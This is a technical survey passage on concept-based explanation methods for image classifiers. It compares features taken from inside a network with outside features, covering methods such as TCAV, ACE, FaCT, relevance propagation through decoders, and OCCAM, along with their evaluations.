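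If the model that proposes concepts shares an encoder with the classifier, its concept list will omit any detail of the picture that the encoder loses, but the classifier cannot rely on that detail either. The danger is that the two models may also share mistakes. Suppose both mistake a patch of dry grass for fur. The concept model proposes "fur", a program removes the patch, and the classifier's score falls, so the experiment appears to confirm that the classifier relies on fur. An unrelated model would be more likely to call the patch grass, but it might also leave out something that the classifier uses. Shared ancestry and shared training data both make the proposed features more likely to cover what the classifier may have learned, but also more likely to repeat its errors.

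### Taking the concepts from inside the network

Kim and colleagues describe a network's internal state as a point in a space whose axes are neurons, and say that people think in a space whose axes are concepts. An interpretation is a function from the first space to the second. For TCAV, they assume that this function is linear, so a concept such as stripes corresponds to a direction in the neuron space.

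1. Collect pictures of striped things and a batch of random pictures. About 30 pictures from a search engine can be enough.
2. Run them all through the network and record the activations in a chosen layer.
3. Train a linear classifier to separate the two sets of activations. The vector $v$ at right angles to its boundary, pointing towards the striped side, is the concept activation vector.
4. For each zebra picture $x$, nudge the activations $a(x)$ a little way along $v$ and see whether the zebra score $g$ rises:

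$$S(x) = \lim_{\epsilon \to 0} \frac{g(a(x) + \epsilon v) - g(a(x))}{\epsilon} = \nabla g(a(x)) \cdot v.$$

5. Report the share of zebra pictures for which $S(x)$ is positive.

If the score rises for 83 of 100 zebra pictures, the result is 0.83. This global explanation reflects only the direction of the effect, so a tiny rise counts as much as a large one.

Any two sets of pictures give a direction, even if both are random. To guard against meaningless directions, Kim and colleagues repeat step 3, typically 500 times, with new random pictures each time. They keep a concept only if its scores differ significantly from 0.5, the value expected if the direction were unrelated to zebras. Passing this test shows that the direction is stable and has some relation to the class, but not that it means "striped". When they sorted pictures of stripes by similarity to a "CEO" direction, pinstripes came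 first. When they sorted pictures of neckties by similarity to a direction learned from pictures of female models, neckties worn by women came first. A direction reflects whatever the example pictures have in common, as the network represents it, and the analyst's label describes only part of this.

TCAV tests only the concepts that a person chooses. Ghorbani and colleagues regard this as its main weakness, because people "might fail to choose the right concepts to query". ACE finds concepts automatically. It cuts 50 pictures of one class into segments at three resolutions, with 15, 50 and 80 segments per picture, to capture textures, parts and whole objects. It resizes each segment to a full picture, runs it through the network and clusters the segments by the distance between their activations. After discarding segments far from the centre of their cluster, it treats each cluster as a concept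 and calculates its TCAV score.

ACE ranked the players' jerseys, not the ball, as the most important concept for "basketball" in Inception-V3, an image classifier trained on ImageNet's thousand classes. Of the 50 training pictures the researchers looked at, 48 had a jersey in them. For "carousel", the lights mattered more than the seats. Someone listing basketball features in advance could easily have left out the jersey.

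The algorithm that makes the features doesn't settle which row of the table a method belongs in. The Naples group factorised a matrix of pixels, and their atoms came from outside the classifier. CRAFT, a later method that Akash, Bhusal and colleagues (2026), in *Naming the Concepts Classifiers Rely On*, use as a baseline, applies the same kind of non-negative factorisation to a matrix of the network's activations:

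$$A \approx U W^\top.$$

Each column of $W$ is a direction in the network's activation space, and $U$ gives the strength of each direction in each picture. Replacing pixels with activations is enough to turn features that are independent of the model into features of the model.

### Outside names for directions inside the model

The directions produced by a factorisation have no names. According to Akash and colleagues, the same factor may highlight the body of a guitar in one picture and its fretboard in another. Several methods from 2025 and 2026 therefore add names from outside, usually through CLIP, and use the classifier to determine what the names refer to.

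*CE-FAM* (Kuroki and Yamasaki, 2025) trains a small network to predict CLIP's vector for a picture from the classifier's activations. It can then compare the predicted vector with CLIP's vector for any phrase, such as "wheel", and trace the comparison back to the activations to find the region of the picture that the classifier's own feature maps associate with the phrase. To measure the concept's contribution, it overwrites the channels that matter most for "wheel", one after another, and records how far the class score falls. The region and the score therefore depend on the classifier's internals, although the word comes from CLIP.

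The regions do not always match what a person would point to. In ResNet50, another standard image classifier, the region matched a human outline closely enough to count as a hit for 44% of whole objects but only 18.5% of object parts. We can't tell from these figures whether the method missed the part or ResNet50 has no clear representation of it. CE-FAM still scored higher than two earlier methods for both objects and parts.

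Akash and colleagues tie names to directions more closely by choosing the names first. They ask a language model for 25 phrases per class, such as "pointy ears" for a cat. Then they move a small red circle over the picture and use CLIP to measure how well each phrase fits each place. These measurements fill the matrix $U$ before the factorisation starts, so the algorithm learns only the directions in $W$, one for each phrase. To explain a new picture, they keep $W$ fixed and compute the coefficients from the classifier's activations alone.

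This assigns a name to a direction, but it cannot guarantee that the direction represents the named concept. The algorithm assigns "pointy ears" to whichever direction best fits CLIP's map of pointy ears. If the classifier represents cat faces as wholes, the direction for cat faces may fit that map quite well and be labeled "pointy ears".

*FaCT* (Parchami-Araghi, Rao and colleagues, 2025) takes the use of internal concepts furthest. It inserts a sparse autoencoder into an image classifier. This small network rewrites the activations at each position in the image as a combination of 8 to 32 concepts from a dictionary of 8,192 or 16,384. The later layers receive only the rewritten activations, so everything that reaches the output passes through the dictionary. The classifier is also of a type whose layers act like a single matrix for any given image, so each class score is an exact sum of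 contributions from the concepts. In one image of a school bus, for example, a concept for the colour yellow supplied 4.3% of the score.

The remainder, which was a problem for the 2020 dictionary method, no longer matters here because the model discards it. But this means that FaCT explains a rebuilt classifier, with an accuracy loss of less than 3%. It cannot explain the decisions of a network that is already in use and must not be changed.

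### The short-circuit argument

Apicella and colleagues object to concepts from inside the classifier, and their targets include TCAV and ACE. They devote only a couple of sentences to the "short-circuit", in which the concepts are closely related to the classifier they are supposed to explain. Spelled out, the argument might run like this:

1. An explanation is for a person who does not understand the classifier, so its terms must already mean something to that person.
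2. TCAV, ACE and similar methods compute their concepts from the classifier.
3. Concepts computed in this way are closely related to the classifier.
4. Terms that are closely related to the classifier share its obscurity or its errors, so an explanation in those terms goes round in a circle.
5. The features should therefore come from somewhere else.

Premise 1 is the general argument for intermediate-level features, which the paper makes elsewhere. Premises 2 and 3 are in the passage. Premise 4 is missing, and the passage uses the word "short-circuit" in its place.

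Premise 2 is true of ACE but only partly true of TCAV, because a person supplies TCAV's example pictures. Apicella and colleagues recognize this. They also object that a collection of striped things is not part of the zebra picture, so the reader still has to find what in the picture corresponds to it.

The argument depends mostly on premise 4, which can mean two things. If it means that features from inside a network must be obscure to people, the experiments with ACE are evidence against it. Ghorbani and colleagues showed 30 people six image segments at a time and asked which one did not belong. Participants were right 99% of the time with ACE's concepts and 97% of the time with hand-labelled concepts. Asked to choose between segments from one concept and random segments from the same class, they picked the concept as more meaningful 95.6% of the time. However, ACE starts from visible pieces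 of images, which gives it an advantage over methods that start from directions in the network's activation space.

A concept taken from the classifier need not look important to it, so Premise 4 doesn't make the evidence circular either. ACE gave a low score to the asphalt under police vans, although asphalt was common enough in the pictures to form its own cluster. TCAV also has a significance test for rejecting concepts.

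A narrower version of the argument still holds. ACE uses the network both to group similar segments and to discard the ones that don't fit. If the network barely distinguishes fox fur from dry grass, some grass will stay in the fur cluster, and a reader who looks at three examples, all of fur, will call the concept "fur". The procedure would not reveal this confusion, because its only measure of similarity comes from the same network. Features from outside the network do not have this fault unless they come from a related model.

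### Are the model's own features more faithful?

An opponent of the short-circuit argument can reply that model-derived concepts ought to be closely related to the model, because features taken from the classifier's own computation are the most likely to match what it relies on. A list from another source contains what people notice or other programs detect, and the basketball jersey example shows that this can differ from what the classifier uses.

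FaCT provides more examples. Parchami-Araghi and colleagues compared its concepts with an existing collection of part labels for ImageNet pictures. One concept responded to the masts of ships, which the collection doesn't label, and another to the blaze on a dog's face, which is finer than any label it has. They also found a small set of concepts that contributed to every decision the model made, which nobody listing the parts of dogs and ships would have thought to include. Deleting these few concepts caused a sharp drop in accuracy.

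Akash and colleagues measured how well the prediction recovers when the top concepts are put back into the activations, and how far it deteriorates when they are taken out. The best score on both tests is 1. On 500 ImageNet classes, their method, which uses concepts with fixed names, scored 0.97 for putting concepts back and 0.90 for taking them out. CRAFT, which can use any directions in the network's space, scored 0.92 and 0.81. FACE, a similar method that also fits its directions to the classifier's outputs, scored 0.95 and 0.94.

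When the method was changed to use unnamed directions and learn the coefficients as well, accuracy stayed about the same but the deletion score fell sharply. Learning a direction without human vocabulary therefore does not automatically make it more faithful. The algorithm's objective also matters, because reconstructing the activations is a different aim from finding what drives the decision. However, these results do not favour features from wholly outside the model, since every method in the comparison learned its directions inside the classifier.

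Defenders of outside features can answer that even a direction that matches a layer's computation exactly may mean nothing to a person until someone interprets it. Parchami-Araghi and colleagues asked 38 volunteers to rate how interpretable FaCT's concepts were on a five-point scale. The concepts scored much higher than the individual channels of the original network, but some from early layers made little sense without help. Highlighting the pixels that activated a concept raised the ratings for early-layer concepts by about half a point on average, and by three points for one concept that turned out to be "background". The features were the same with and without highlighting, so how interpretable people found them depended on the display.

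Interpreting the features also brings back the outside vocabulary. To name FaCT's concepts, the researchers used CLIP-Dissect, which looks for common English words whose match with the pictures, as measured by CLIP, follows the concept's activity. In a basketball picture that the model had classified as volleyball, they described two of the concepts as "person with shirt" and "limbs". The best of the program's top three suggestions for each were "rugby" and "flexible", respectively. A reader told that the model had confused the sports because of something flexible would have an explanation that is based on the right feature but is of no use.

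People disagree about names too, even when they easily see what belongs together. When Ghorbani and colleagues asked their 30 participants to describe each of ACE's concepts in one word, an average of 56% chose the most common word or a synonym. For one set of segments, 19 people wrote "human" or "person" and 8 wrote "face" or "head". This difference matters for knowing whether the classifier would still work on people seen from behind.

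The main risk with features from outside the classifier is that the list leaves out something the classifier uses, while the main risk with features from inside it is that they are misnamed. Looking at more explanations of the same kind will not reveal either fault. To find out whether the list is incomplete, researchers can test how much of the classifier's behaviour the listed features account for. They can check a doubtful name by testing whether the feature still responds to new pictures that fit the name but differ from the examples it was based on, such as pictures of people with their backs to the camera.

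## Passing relevance scores from the model to outside features

The Naples group's later methods score outside features by extending relevance propagation one step past the pixels, to the features from which the pixels are reconstructed. The group did this for superpixels and dictionary atoms in 2020 and for nested segments in 2021. In 2022 it published a general method that also covers auto-encoders. The group's experiments are small and now mainly of historical interest, but other researchers still use the same technique, mostly on signals such as sound.

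### A decoder in front of the classifier

The method needs an encoder $E$, which turns a picture $x$ into a list of feature values $h$, and a decoder $D$, which turns $h$ back into a picture. In the 2022 version, Apicella and colleagues explain a classifier $M$ as follows.

1. Encode the picture: $h = E(x)$.
2. Decode the result. $D(h)$ is usually an imperfect copy of the picture.
3. Compute the remainder, $r = x - D(h)$.
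4. Attach the decoder to the front of the classifier and add the remainder in between. This makes one longer network, $h \mapsto M(D(h) + r)$.
5. Feed $h$ to the longer network. Since $D(h) + r = x$, the classifier receives the exact picture and gives its usual output.
6. Run a relevance method backwards from the class score, through $M$ to the pixels and then through $D$ to $h$.

The remainder $r$ enters as the bias of a layer whose weights are all zero, so it does not depend on $h$. This corrects a flaw in the earlier dictionary search, which gave the classifier only an approximate copy of the image.

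With superpixels or dictionary atoms the decoder is linear, and we can write the last part of step 6 in one line. Let $v_{ij}$ be the amount that one unit of feature $i$ adds to pixel $j$, so that $x_j = \sum_i h_i v_{ij} + r_j$. The basic rule of Bach and colleagues divides a unit's relevance among its inputs in proportion to what each of them contributed. If pixel $j$ has relevance $R_j$, and the remainder counts as one of the contributors, feature $i$ receives

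$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{h_i v_{ij}}{x_j}\, R_j .$$

For example, a pixel might have value 0.8 and relevance 0.4. If one atom contributes 0.5 to the value, another contributes 0.1 and the remainder contributes 0.2, the atoms receive relevances of 0.25 and 0.05. The remainder receives the other 0.1, which is left out of the explanation. Some versions of the rule exclude biases, such as this remainder, when dividing the relevance. The atoms would then share the whole 0.4, receiving about 0.33 and 0.07.

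Relevance propagation is a family of rules, and Bach and colleagues warn that keeping the total constant does not by itself make the scores meaningful. Suppose a linear classifier adds 3 for one feature and subtracts 1 for another, giving an output of 2. The natural scores are 3 and −1. A rule that divides the output in proportion to the size of each contribution, ignoring signs, gives 1.5 and 0.5. These scores also add up to 2, but the second presents evidence against the class as evidence for it. The encoder and decoder determine which features get scores, but the analyst must still choose a rule for dividing the relevance among them.

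### Flat segments

The simplest feature set comes from cutting the picture into segments once, as LIME does. Each segment becomes a vector with its own pixel values and zeros everywhere else. The code $h$ is all ones, and the segments add up to the picture with no remainder.

Each pixel belongs to one segment, so the fraction in the formula is 1 for that segment and 0 for the others. A segment's score is therefore the sum of its pixels' scores. Suppose a picture has four pixels with relevance 0.5, 0.1, −0.2 and 0.3. If the first two form segment A and the last two form segment B, then A gets 0.6 and B gets 0.1. The pixel scores and the segment scores both add up to 0.7.

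With flat segments and a rule that conserves relevance, the decoder only does sums that a person could do from an ordinary heatmap. This weakens one piece of evidence in the 2020 paper. In a photo of a Bedlington terrier among several people, the new method picked out the dog's face and LIME did not. Apicella and colleagues note that their result agrees with the pixel heatmap from relevance propagation, but it had to agree because it consists of sums over that heatmap.

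Adding scores can also hide their opposite signs. Segment B looks like weak support for the class, although one of its pixels counts for the class and the other against it. In a more extreme case, a segment whose two halves score 0.9 and −0.85 would get 0.05, and a reader would conclude that it hardly mattered. Listing the positive and negative totals separately would avoid this.

Summing relevance over pixels also favors large segments. VGG16, the image classifier in most of these experiments, takes pictures of about 50,000 pixels. A sky of 30,000 pixels with relevance 0.00001 each would score 0.3, while a beak of 500 pixels with relevance 0.0004 each would score 0.2. The sky would rank higher even though each beak pixel is forty times as relevant. The sum correctly measures how much the whole region contributed, but it is a poor guide to which part of the picture is distinctive.

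For the 2022 experiments the group used the α-β rule, which handles positive and negative contributions separately and weights them by $\alpha$ and $\beta$, where $\alpha + \beta = 1$. Samek, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned*, set $\alpha = 2$ and $\beta = -1$. The rule conserves relevance only at units that receive contributions of both signs, but each pixel in the flat decoder receives a single contribution. If the rule ran unchanged through the decoder with these weights, a pixel with a positive value would pass on twice its relevance, and a pixel with a negative value would pass on its relevance with the sign reversed. Negative values are common when software centres the pixel values on zero. An implementation would need another rule for the decoder, or could add up the pixel scores instead.

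### Nested segments

A single segmentation fixes the size of the parts in advance, but one reader may want to know that the head mattered and another that the beak did. In *Explanations in terms of Hierarchically organised Middle Level Features*, Apicella, Giugliano and colleagues (2021) therefore segment the same picture several times, from coarse to fine. The segmentation algorithm must keep every coarse boundary at all finer scales, and boundaries must stay in place as regions merge, so that each coarse segment is made up of whole finer segments.

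This allows them to write the nesting as a network whose weights are zeros and ones, with a 1 wherever a finer segment lies inside a coarser one. In the four-pixel picture, let the coarse level consist of A and B, and let the fine level keep A whole but split B into its two pixels. The layers are

$$W^1 = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \quad W^2 = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 & 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 & 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 & 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \quad W^3 = \begin{pmatrix} x_1 & & & \\ & x_2 & & \\ & & x_3 & \\ & & & x_4 \end{pmatrix}.$$

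An input of $(1, 1)$, one for each coarse segment, becomes $(1, 1, 1)$ after the first layer, $(1, 1, 1, 1)$ after the second and the original picture after the third. Passing relevance back through the layers gives scores of 0.6, −0.2 and 0.3 for the fine segments, and 0.6 and 0.1 for the coarse ones. B's coarse score of 0.1 is the sum of −0.2 and 0.3, so only the fine scores show that B's two parts have opposite effects.

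To produce an explanation, the researchers choose the most relevant coarse segment, then the most relevant segment inside it, and so on down. (In their 2022 illustrations, they follow the top two coarse segments.) If a coarse segment's halves score 0.9 and −0.85, its own score is only 0.05, so the reader may never see those halves, even if one of them has the highest score of any fine segment in the picture.

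In a 2021 example, VGG16 recognised a bald eagle, and the explanation highlighted the head at the coarse level and the head plumage and beak at the fine level. For a flamingo, the body scored highest and the sky second, and within the body the S-shaped neck scored highest. The sky also ranked second for a pelican. VGG16 may have learned to associate these birds with open sky, or the sky may have scored highly because it filled so much of the picture. Dividing each score by the number of pixels in its region would help distinguish these possibilities.

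LIME can also run on a coarse segmentation and then on a fine one. For an image of a sports car, it selected the same coarse segment as the new method, the bodywork. But LIME fits a new surrogate model for each segmentation, so the bodywork's score has no fixed relation to the scores of its parts. When segments are nested and the rule for passing relevance conserves the total, each coarse segment's score is the sum of the scores of the finer segments inside it.

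Unlike the dictionary paper, the 2022 paper explains two of the classifier's mistakes. VGG16 labelled a dog of another breed a poodle, and the relevant segments included the dog's wig. It labelled a cat a bow tie, apparently because the cat's head was at the neck of a shirt, with the rest of its body hidden. Apicella and colleagues offer these as probable causes. The wig explanation is easy to test, because if it is right, painting out the wig should stop VGG16 from labelling the dog a poodle.

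### The latent variables of an auto-encoder

Segments can only express where something is, so the 2022 paper uses a variational auto-encoder (VAE) for properties that are not regions, such as hair length or the direction of a face. A VAE compresses a picture into a short list of numbers called latent variables, and a penalty during training keeps them close to a standard bell curve around zero. The paper's version is a β-VAE, which has a heavier penalty that encourages each variable to control a separate property.

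The encoder described each photograph in the Aberdeen face collection with ten latent variables. The decoder is now a network of several layers, so the one-line formula no longer applies, but relevance propagation works through it as it does through the classifier. This gives one score for each variable. Ten variables cannot capture every detail of a photograph, so the scores don't reflect any use the classifier makes of the missing details.

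The auto-encoder's ten variables come without labels. To interpret the two with the highest relevance scores, the researchers varied each one while holding the rest fixed and looked at the decoded images. The hair changed in length and style, which seems a plausible basis for classifying faces as male or female. This interpretation still depends on the researchers' own reading of the images. A variable that changed hair, jaw and lighting together would be hard to name, and the β-VAE's penalty makes such mixtures less likely but does not rule them out.

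Both rules that Samek and colleagues give also create a difficulty for latent variables. They give each input a share of the relevance in proportion to its value times a weight, so a latent variable whose value is zero gets a score of zero, however strongly the classifier would respond if the variable changed. This makes some sense for a segment, where zero means that the segment is absent, but zero is the middle of a latent variable's range. If one variable stood for hair length, a person with hair of average length could get a score of zero for hair, even if longer or shorter hair would change the classifier's answer.

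### Region flipping

The Naples researchers compared their scores with LIME's using region flipping, the same test they had used on the dictionary search. The test replaces regions with noise in order of relevance and averages the fall in the classifier's score. Samek and colleagues had developed it for heatmaps.

The average is called the area over the perturbation curve, or AOPC, and it counts the undamaged picture as step 0. Suppose a picture has three regions and a score of 0.9. If a good ranking lowers the score to 0.3, 0.1 and 0, the falls are 0, 0.6, 0.8 and 0.9, and the AOPC is 0.575. The reverse order might give scores of 0.8, 0.6 and 0, for an AOPC of 0.325. Both orders end at the same score because the whole picture is noise by then.

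Replacing regions in any order eventually destroys a picture, so the comparison needs a baseline that replaces them in random order. Samek and colleagues tested three kinds of heatmap on three collections of pictures, and on one collection the heatmaps based on simple derivatives did worse than random order. They used 5,040 pictures from each collection, replaced the first 100 regions of 9 by 9 pixels (15.7% of the picture), and repeated this ten times to even out the noise.

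The Naples group's 2022 tests were much smaller, with 100 random pictures from STL-10 (ten kinds of animals and vehicles) and 50 Aberdeen faces. The researchers took a VGG16 model trained on ImageNet and trained it further on some of the faces. They used one level of segments for the flat method and three for the nested method. The average AOPC at the last step was as follows:

| | STL-10 (100 pictures) | Aberdeen faces (50 pictures) |
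|---|---|---|
| LIME | 0.042 | 0.014 |
| Flat segments | 0.598 | 0.571 |
| Nested segments | 0.732 | 0.661 |

LIME's figures are far lower than those of the other two, low enough to need an explanation. If they are plain averages, covering the regions that LIME ranked highest hardly affected the classifier. If they are differences from random order, which is how the group plotted its curves in 2020, LIME ranked the regions barely better than chance. The paper plots random order alongside LIME and the nested method, but its tables have no row for random order.

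The Naples researchers had suggested in 2020 that LIME's surrogate model misses the classifier's real reasons, which may partly explain the gap between the methods. LIME may also have run under poor conditions. To make the comparison fair, the group gave LIME the same segments as its own method, and if there were several hundred, a surrogate fitted to about a thousand variants would have very noisy weights. The group's summaries are also more modest than the table. The 2021 paper calls the results comparable to LIME's or better in most cases, and the 2022 conclusion still uses the phrase "comparable performances".

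The advantage of nested over flat segments also has more than one possible cause. In the nested test, the researchers replaced every part of one coarse region with noise before starting on the next, even if a fine segment elsewhere had a higher score. Removing a whole region, such as a head, may disrupt classification more than removing the same number of scattered segments, however good the scores are. More generally, it is unclear whether images full of noise are a fair test for a classifier that was not trained on them.

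For the auto-encoder, the group added noise to the latent variables in order of relevance and decoded the result, which gave an AOPC of 0.595. This value appears in the paper's STL-10 table, although the experiment used 50 Aberdeen faces. The group also warns against comparing it with the other values, because changing one latent variable can alter the whole picture, while adding noise to a segment changes only that segment. The test can show that the ranking of latent variables beats a random ranking, but not whether hair length is a better feature for an explanation than a segment containing the hair.

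### Access to the network

The scores still depend on the classifier's internals, and Apicella and colleagues state in the 2020 paper that the method is "not a model-agnostic approach". Relevance propagation needs the weights and activations of every layer, so someone who can only send pictures to a company's server and read the answers cannot use it. Besides neural networks, Bach and colleagues also derive it for some older image classifiers that compute their answer in stages.

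The 2022 paper allows any method that produces a relevance map, not just relevance propagation, as long as it works on both the classifier and the decoder. Vielhaben, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2023), in *Explainable AI for Time Series via Virtual Inspection Layers*, reach the same conclusion for sound and other signals, where a single time point means nothing to a listener. They place two layers in front of the model, one that converts the signal into frequencies and one that converts it back. The conversion is exact, so it leaves no remainder, and they prove that the relevance of the frequencies adds up to the relevance of the time points.

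One model classified speakers by sex from recordings with 92% accuracy. The relevance scores over time were spread almost evenly across the loud parts of the recording, which did not explain the classification. When the scores were expressed over frequency instead, they were concentrated between 180 and 200 Hz, a pitch typical of female voices, and at multiples of that pitch.

Kechris, Dan and Atienza (2025), in *Time series saliency maps*, extend the idea to any invertible and differentiable transform $T$. They replace relevance propagation with integrated gradients, a method that follows the model's output along a straight line from a neutral baseline to the actual input. With $z = T(x)$ for the features and $\hat z$ for the baseline, the score of a real-valued feature is

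$$R_i = (z_i - \hat z_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial (f \circ T^{-1})}{\partial z_i}\, dt ,$$

where the derivative is taken at each point along the line. The scores add up to the difference between the model's output for the input and its output for the baseline. Here the analyst chooses the baseline openly, and it can be the same signal with one component filtered out. This would also help with the latent variable whose value happens to be zero, since its score would be measured from a chosen alternative. *One Wave To Explain Them All* (2024) applies a similar calculation to wavelets, which describe a picture, a sound or a volume by position and scale together. All of these methods give the user a choice of outside features, and in the forms that their inventors tested, they all need the model's layers or its gradients.

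Using the decoder requires only queries to the classifier, since anyone can change one entry of $h$, decode the result, add the remainder and send the classifier the new picture. *Beyond Pixels* (2024) also uses only queries, but with nested segments. A large pretrained segmentation model supplies the segments, an algorithm arranges them in a tree by how they overlap, and LIME's surrogate model scores them at the level of detail the user selects.

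*Towards Fast and Disentangled Counterfactuals for Visual Foundation Models* (Bender, Kunz and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that does something similar for features that are not regions. It uses a frozen encoder such as CLIP, a dictionary of directions in the encoder's space, and a decoder that generates pictures. To test a feature, the system moves the picture's code along one direction, decodes it, and checks whether the real classifier's answer changes. The decoder starts from a code recovered from the original picture, which preserves details that the edit doesn't touch, as the remainder does in the Naples method. The edits need no gradients from the classifier, though the system first fits a linear approximation of the classifier in the encoder's space.

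Their main example is a classifier that distinguishes railway freight cars from passenger cars. It is built on DINOv3, an image model from Meta, while the 6,144 directions come from CLIP. The most active direction in these pictures is "trains", which doesn't help tell the two classes apart. When the directions were ranked by how many edits changed the classifier's answer, rail tracks, with 40 such edits, and graffiti ranked high. From the edited pictures, the researchers also learned that the direction labelled "tracks" stands for a central view down a receding track, not for rails in general. When they retrained the classifier to ignore this cue, its average accuracy over pictures of both classes, with and without tracks, rose from 96.4% to 97.2%.

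## Concepts named in words and removed from the image

Latent variables and learned atoms have no names. Since 2023, several groups have instead taken their features from large models that others had trained for different purposes. The first of these models could outline objects in an image, and later ones could also name them. The classifier then only has to score edited images, so in principle these methods need only query access to it.

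### Outlines without names

*Explain Any Concept* (Sun, Ma and colleagues, 2023) is an early method of this kind, now mainly of historical interest. It replaces LIME's superpixels with segments from SAM (Segment Anything Model), which Meta trained to outline objects and their parts. A SAM segment is more likely than a superpixel to cover a whole dog or its head. Sun and colleagues call these segments concepts, but SAM doesn't name them, so the reader has to recognise each one.

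The method scores segments by their Shapley values, which come from game theory, where they divide a team's winnings among its players. A segment's Shapley value is the average rise in the class score when that segment is uncovered, taken over all the sets of other segments that might already be visible. Write $u(S)$ for the score of a picture that shows only the segments in $S$. With $n$ segments, segment $i$ gets

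$$\phi_i = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{s=0}^{n-1}\binom{n-1}{s}^{-1}\sum_{|S|=s}\big[u(S\cup\{i\}) - u(S)\big],$$

where $S$ runs over the sets of $s$ segments that leave out $i$.

The number of sets doubles with every extra segment, so Sun and colleagues sample them. Even with sampling, explaining one picture with the original classifier, ResNet-50, took more than 24 hours. They therefore query the classifier a limited number of times and train a surrogate model for that one picture:

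$$f'(b) = f_{\text{last}}(h(b)).$$

Here $b$ is a binary vector that marks which segments are visible, as in LIME; $h$ is a small new network; and $f_{\text{last}}$ is a copy of the classifier's last layer. The paper describes the method as model-agnostic, but copying the last layer requires access to the network.

Sun and colleagues tested how much the copied layer matters. They started from a fully hidden picture, uncovered the segments in order of importance, and averaged the class score along the way, so a better ranking gets a higher value. On ImageNet pictures, the surrogate scored 81.8 with the copied layer and 50.4 without it. But a plain linear surrogate, which needs only queries, scored 78.1 and took 36 seconds per picture instead of 245. On COCO, a collection of everyday scenes, the linear surrogate fell further behind, scoring 74.9 against 87.1. A query-only version is therefore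 possible but less accurate, and it is close to LIME with better segments.

People seem to prefer the better segments. Six graduate students compared explanations from eight methods for 200 pictures, with three students judging each picture. At least two of the three agreed on 184 pictures, and for 137 of these they chose *Explain Any Concept* as the easiest to understand.

*ShapBPT* (2026), which describes a rival method, points out two weaknesses in the SAM-based method. SAM's segments may overlap, but the Shapley calculation treats them as separate players. If one segment is a person and another is the person's shirt, hiding the person hides the shirt too. The SAM-based method also segments the picture only once, so it cannot recover a detail that SAM missed.

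### From a word to a missing object

OCCAM, which Russo and colleagues published in May 2026, adds names and drops the surrogate. It explains a picture $x$ as follows.

1. Ask Gemma 3 to list the concepts in the picture. There is no fixed vocabulary, so each picture gets its own list.
2. Give each name to SAM 3, a successor of SAM that accepts short phrases. According to *SAM 3* (2025), a phrase such as "yellow school bus" returns an outline of every matching object. A separate part of the network judges whether the thing is present at all. If SAM 3 returns no valid outline, OCCAM drops the concept, which gives some protection against things that Gemma only imagined.
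3. Cut out the outlined region and let LaMa, a model for repairing pictures, fill the gap to match the surroundings.
4. Send the edited picture $\tilde{x}_k$ to the classifier and record the fall in the score of the class it originally chose, $\hat{y}$:

$$s_k = f_{\hat{y}}(x) - f_{\hat{y}}(\tilde{x}_k).$$

In the main example, a classifier gives a picture a 45% probability for "macaw", and Gemma lists the concepts "eye", "beak", "feathers" and "macaw". Removing the eye raises the probability to 56%, removing the beak leaves it at 45%, removing the feathers lowers it to 14%, and removing the macaw lowers it to 0.02%. The relevance scores are therefore −0.11, 0, 0.31 and about 0.45. Unlike Shapley values, these scores need not add up to the original probability, because OCCAM removes each concept from the complete picture and the regions overlap.

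Russo and colleagues compared OCCAM with CE-FAM, which finds concept regions from the classifier's own activations. They used Broden, a collection of pictures with outlined objects, parts, materials and colours. OCCAM produced usable concepts for 99.6% of the pictures, and CE-FAM for 82.0%. Gemma and SAM 3 can evidently name and outline something in almost any picture, but we can't tell from this whether the classifier relies on it.

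The researchers then removed both methods' regions in the same way from 15,380 pictures and measured the percentage fall in the class score, counting any rise as zero. For ResNet50, the average fall over all the removed concepts was 47.19% with OCCAM, only slightly more than the 44.18% with CE-FAM. The largest fall in each picture averaged 93.89% with OCCAM and 84.14% with CE-FAM. The margins were similar for two other classifiers.

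The second comparison tested how well each method locates the labelled object in a picture. It used ImageNet-S, which supplies an outline of that object, and counted a hit when a method's region matched the outline closely enough. OCCAM did not do better overall. On ViT-B/16, a transformer-based classifier, CE-FAM had a hit rate of 78% against OCCAM's 66%, and it also did better on the two other measures of overlap. On ResNet50, CE-FAM had the higher hit rate, 74% against 68%, though OCCAM placed slightly more of its map inside the outline. OCCAM did better on all three measures only on the smaller ResNet18, where its hit rate was 68% against CE-FAM's 53%.

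OCCAM's hit rate hardly changes from one classifier to the next because SAM 3 outlines objects without using the classifier. The classifier affects OCCAM's result only through a step that Russo and colleagues added for this test. They weighted the outlines with Grad-CAM, a heatmap method that uses the network's gradients, to produce graded maps like those of the other methods. The same hit rate therefore means something different for OCCAM than for CE-FAM. A miss by CE-FAM may mean that the classifier does not represent the object where a person sees it, while a miss by OCCAM mostly reflects the performance of the programs that named and outlined the object.

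### When the concept is the class

The top concept in the macaw picture was "macaw". The classifier stops labelling the picture "macaw" when the bird is removed, but this reveals almost nothing about which features it uses. Any classifier that recognises macaws from the bird itself would behave the same way, whether it relied on the beak, the colours or the outline of the tail.

Such concepts score very well on OCCAM's measures. In the macaw example, the percentage falls are 0 for the eye, 0 for the beak, 69 for the feathers and almost 100 for the macaw. Leaving "macaw" off the list would lower the average fall from 42 to 23 and the largest from almost 100 to 69, even though that concept does not explain how the classifier recognises the bird. Some of the 93.89% may come from concepts of this kind, but Russo and colleagues do not report how often the top concept was the class itself or a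 near-synonym.

Global explanations have the same problem. OCCAM stores every removal in a database, which a language model can query to describe how the classifier recognises a class. According to the model's description for macaws, the classifier relied most on "parrot", "avian", "tropical bird", "macaw" and "plumage", and little on the beak or the eye. Four of these five cues are names for the bird or a wider group that includes it.

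Readers may not notice the gap. Four other language models and 30 crowd workers rated how well such reports for five classes were grounded in a set of pictures, on a scale from 1 to 5. Reports written from the database averaged 4.78, and those written from plain summaries of the same results averaged 4.31. A report that says a macaw classifier relies on parrots fits pictures of macaws, so it can earn a high rating without explaining the classifier's decisions.

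A class-naming concept can still be a useful check. If OCCAM removed the wolf from one of the husky classifier's snowy pictures and filled the gap with more snow, the score might hardly fall, which would show that the classifier was relying on the snow. The removal is less informative when the score drops sharply, as it did for the macaw. We then learn that the background alone was not enough for the classifier, but not which features of the bird it used.

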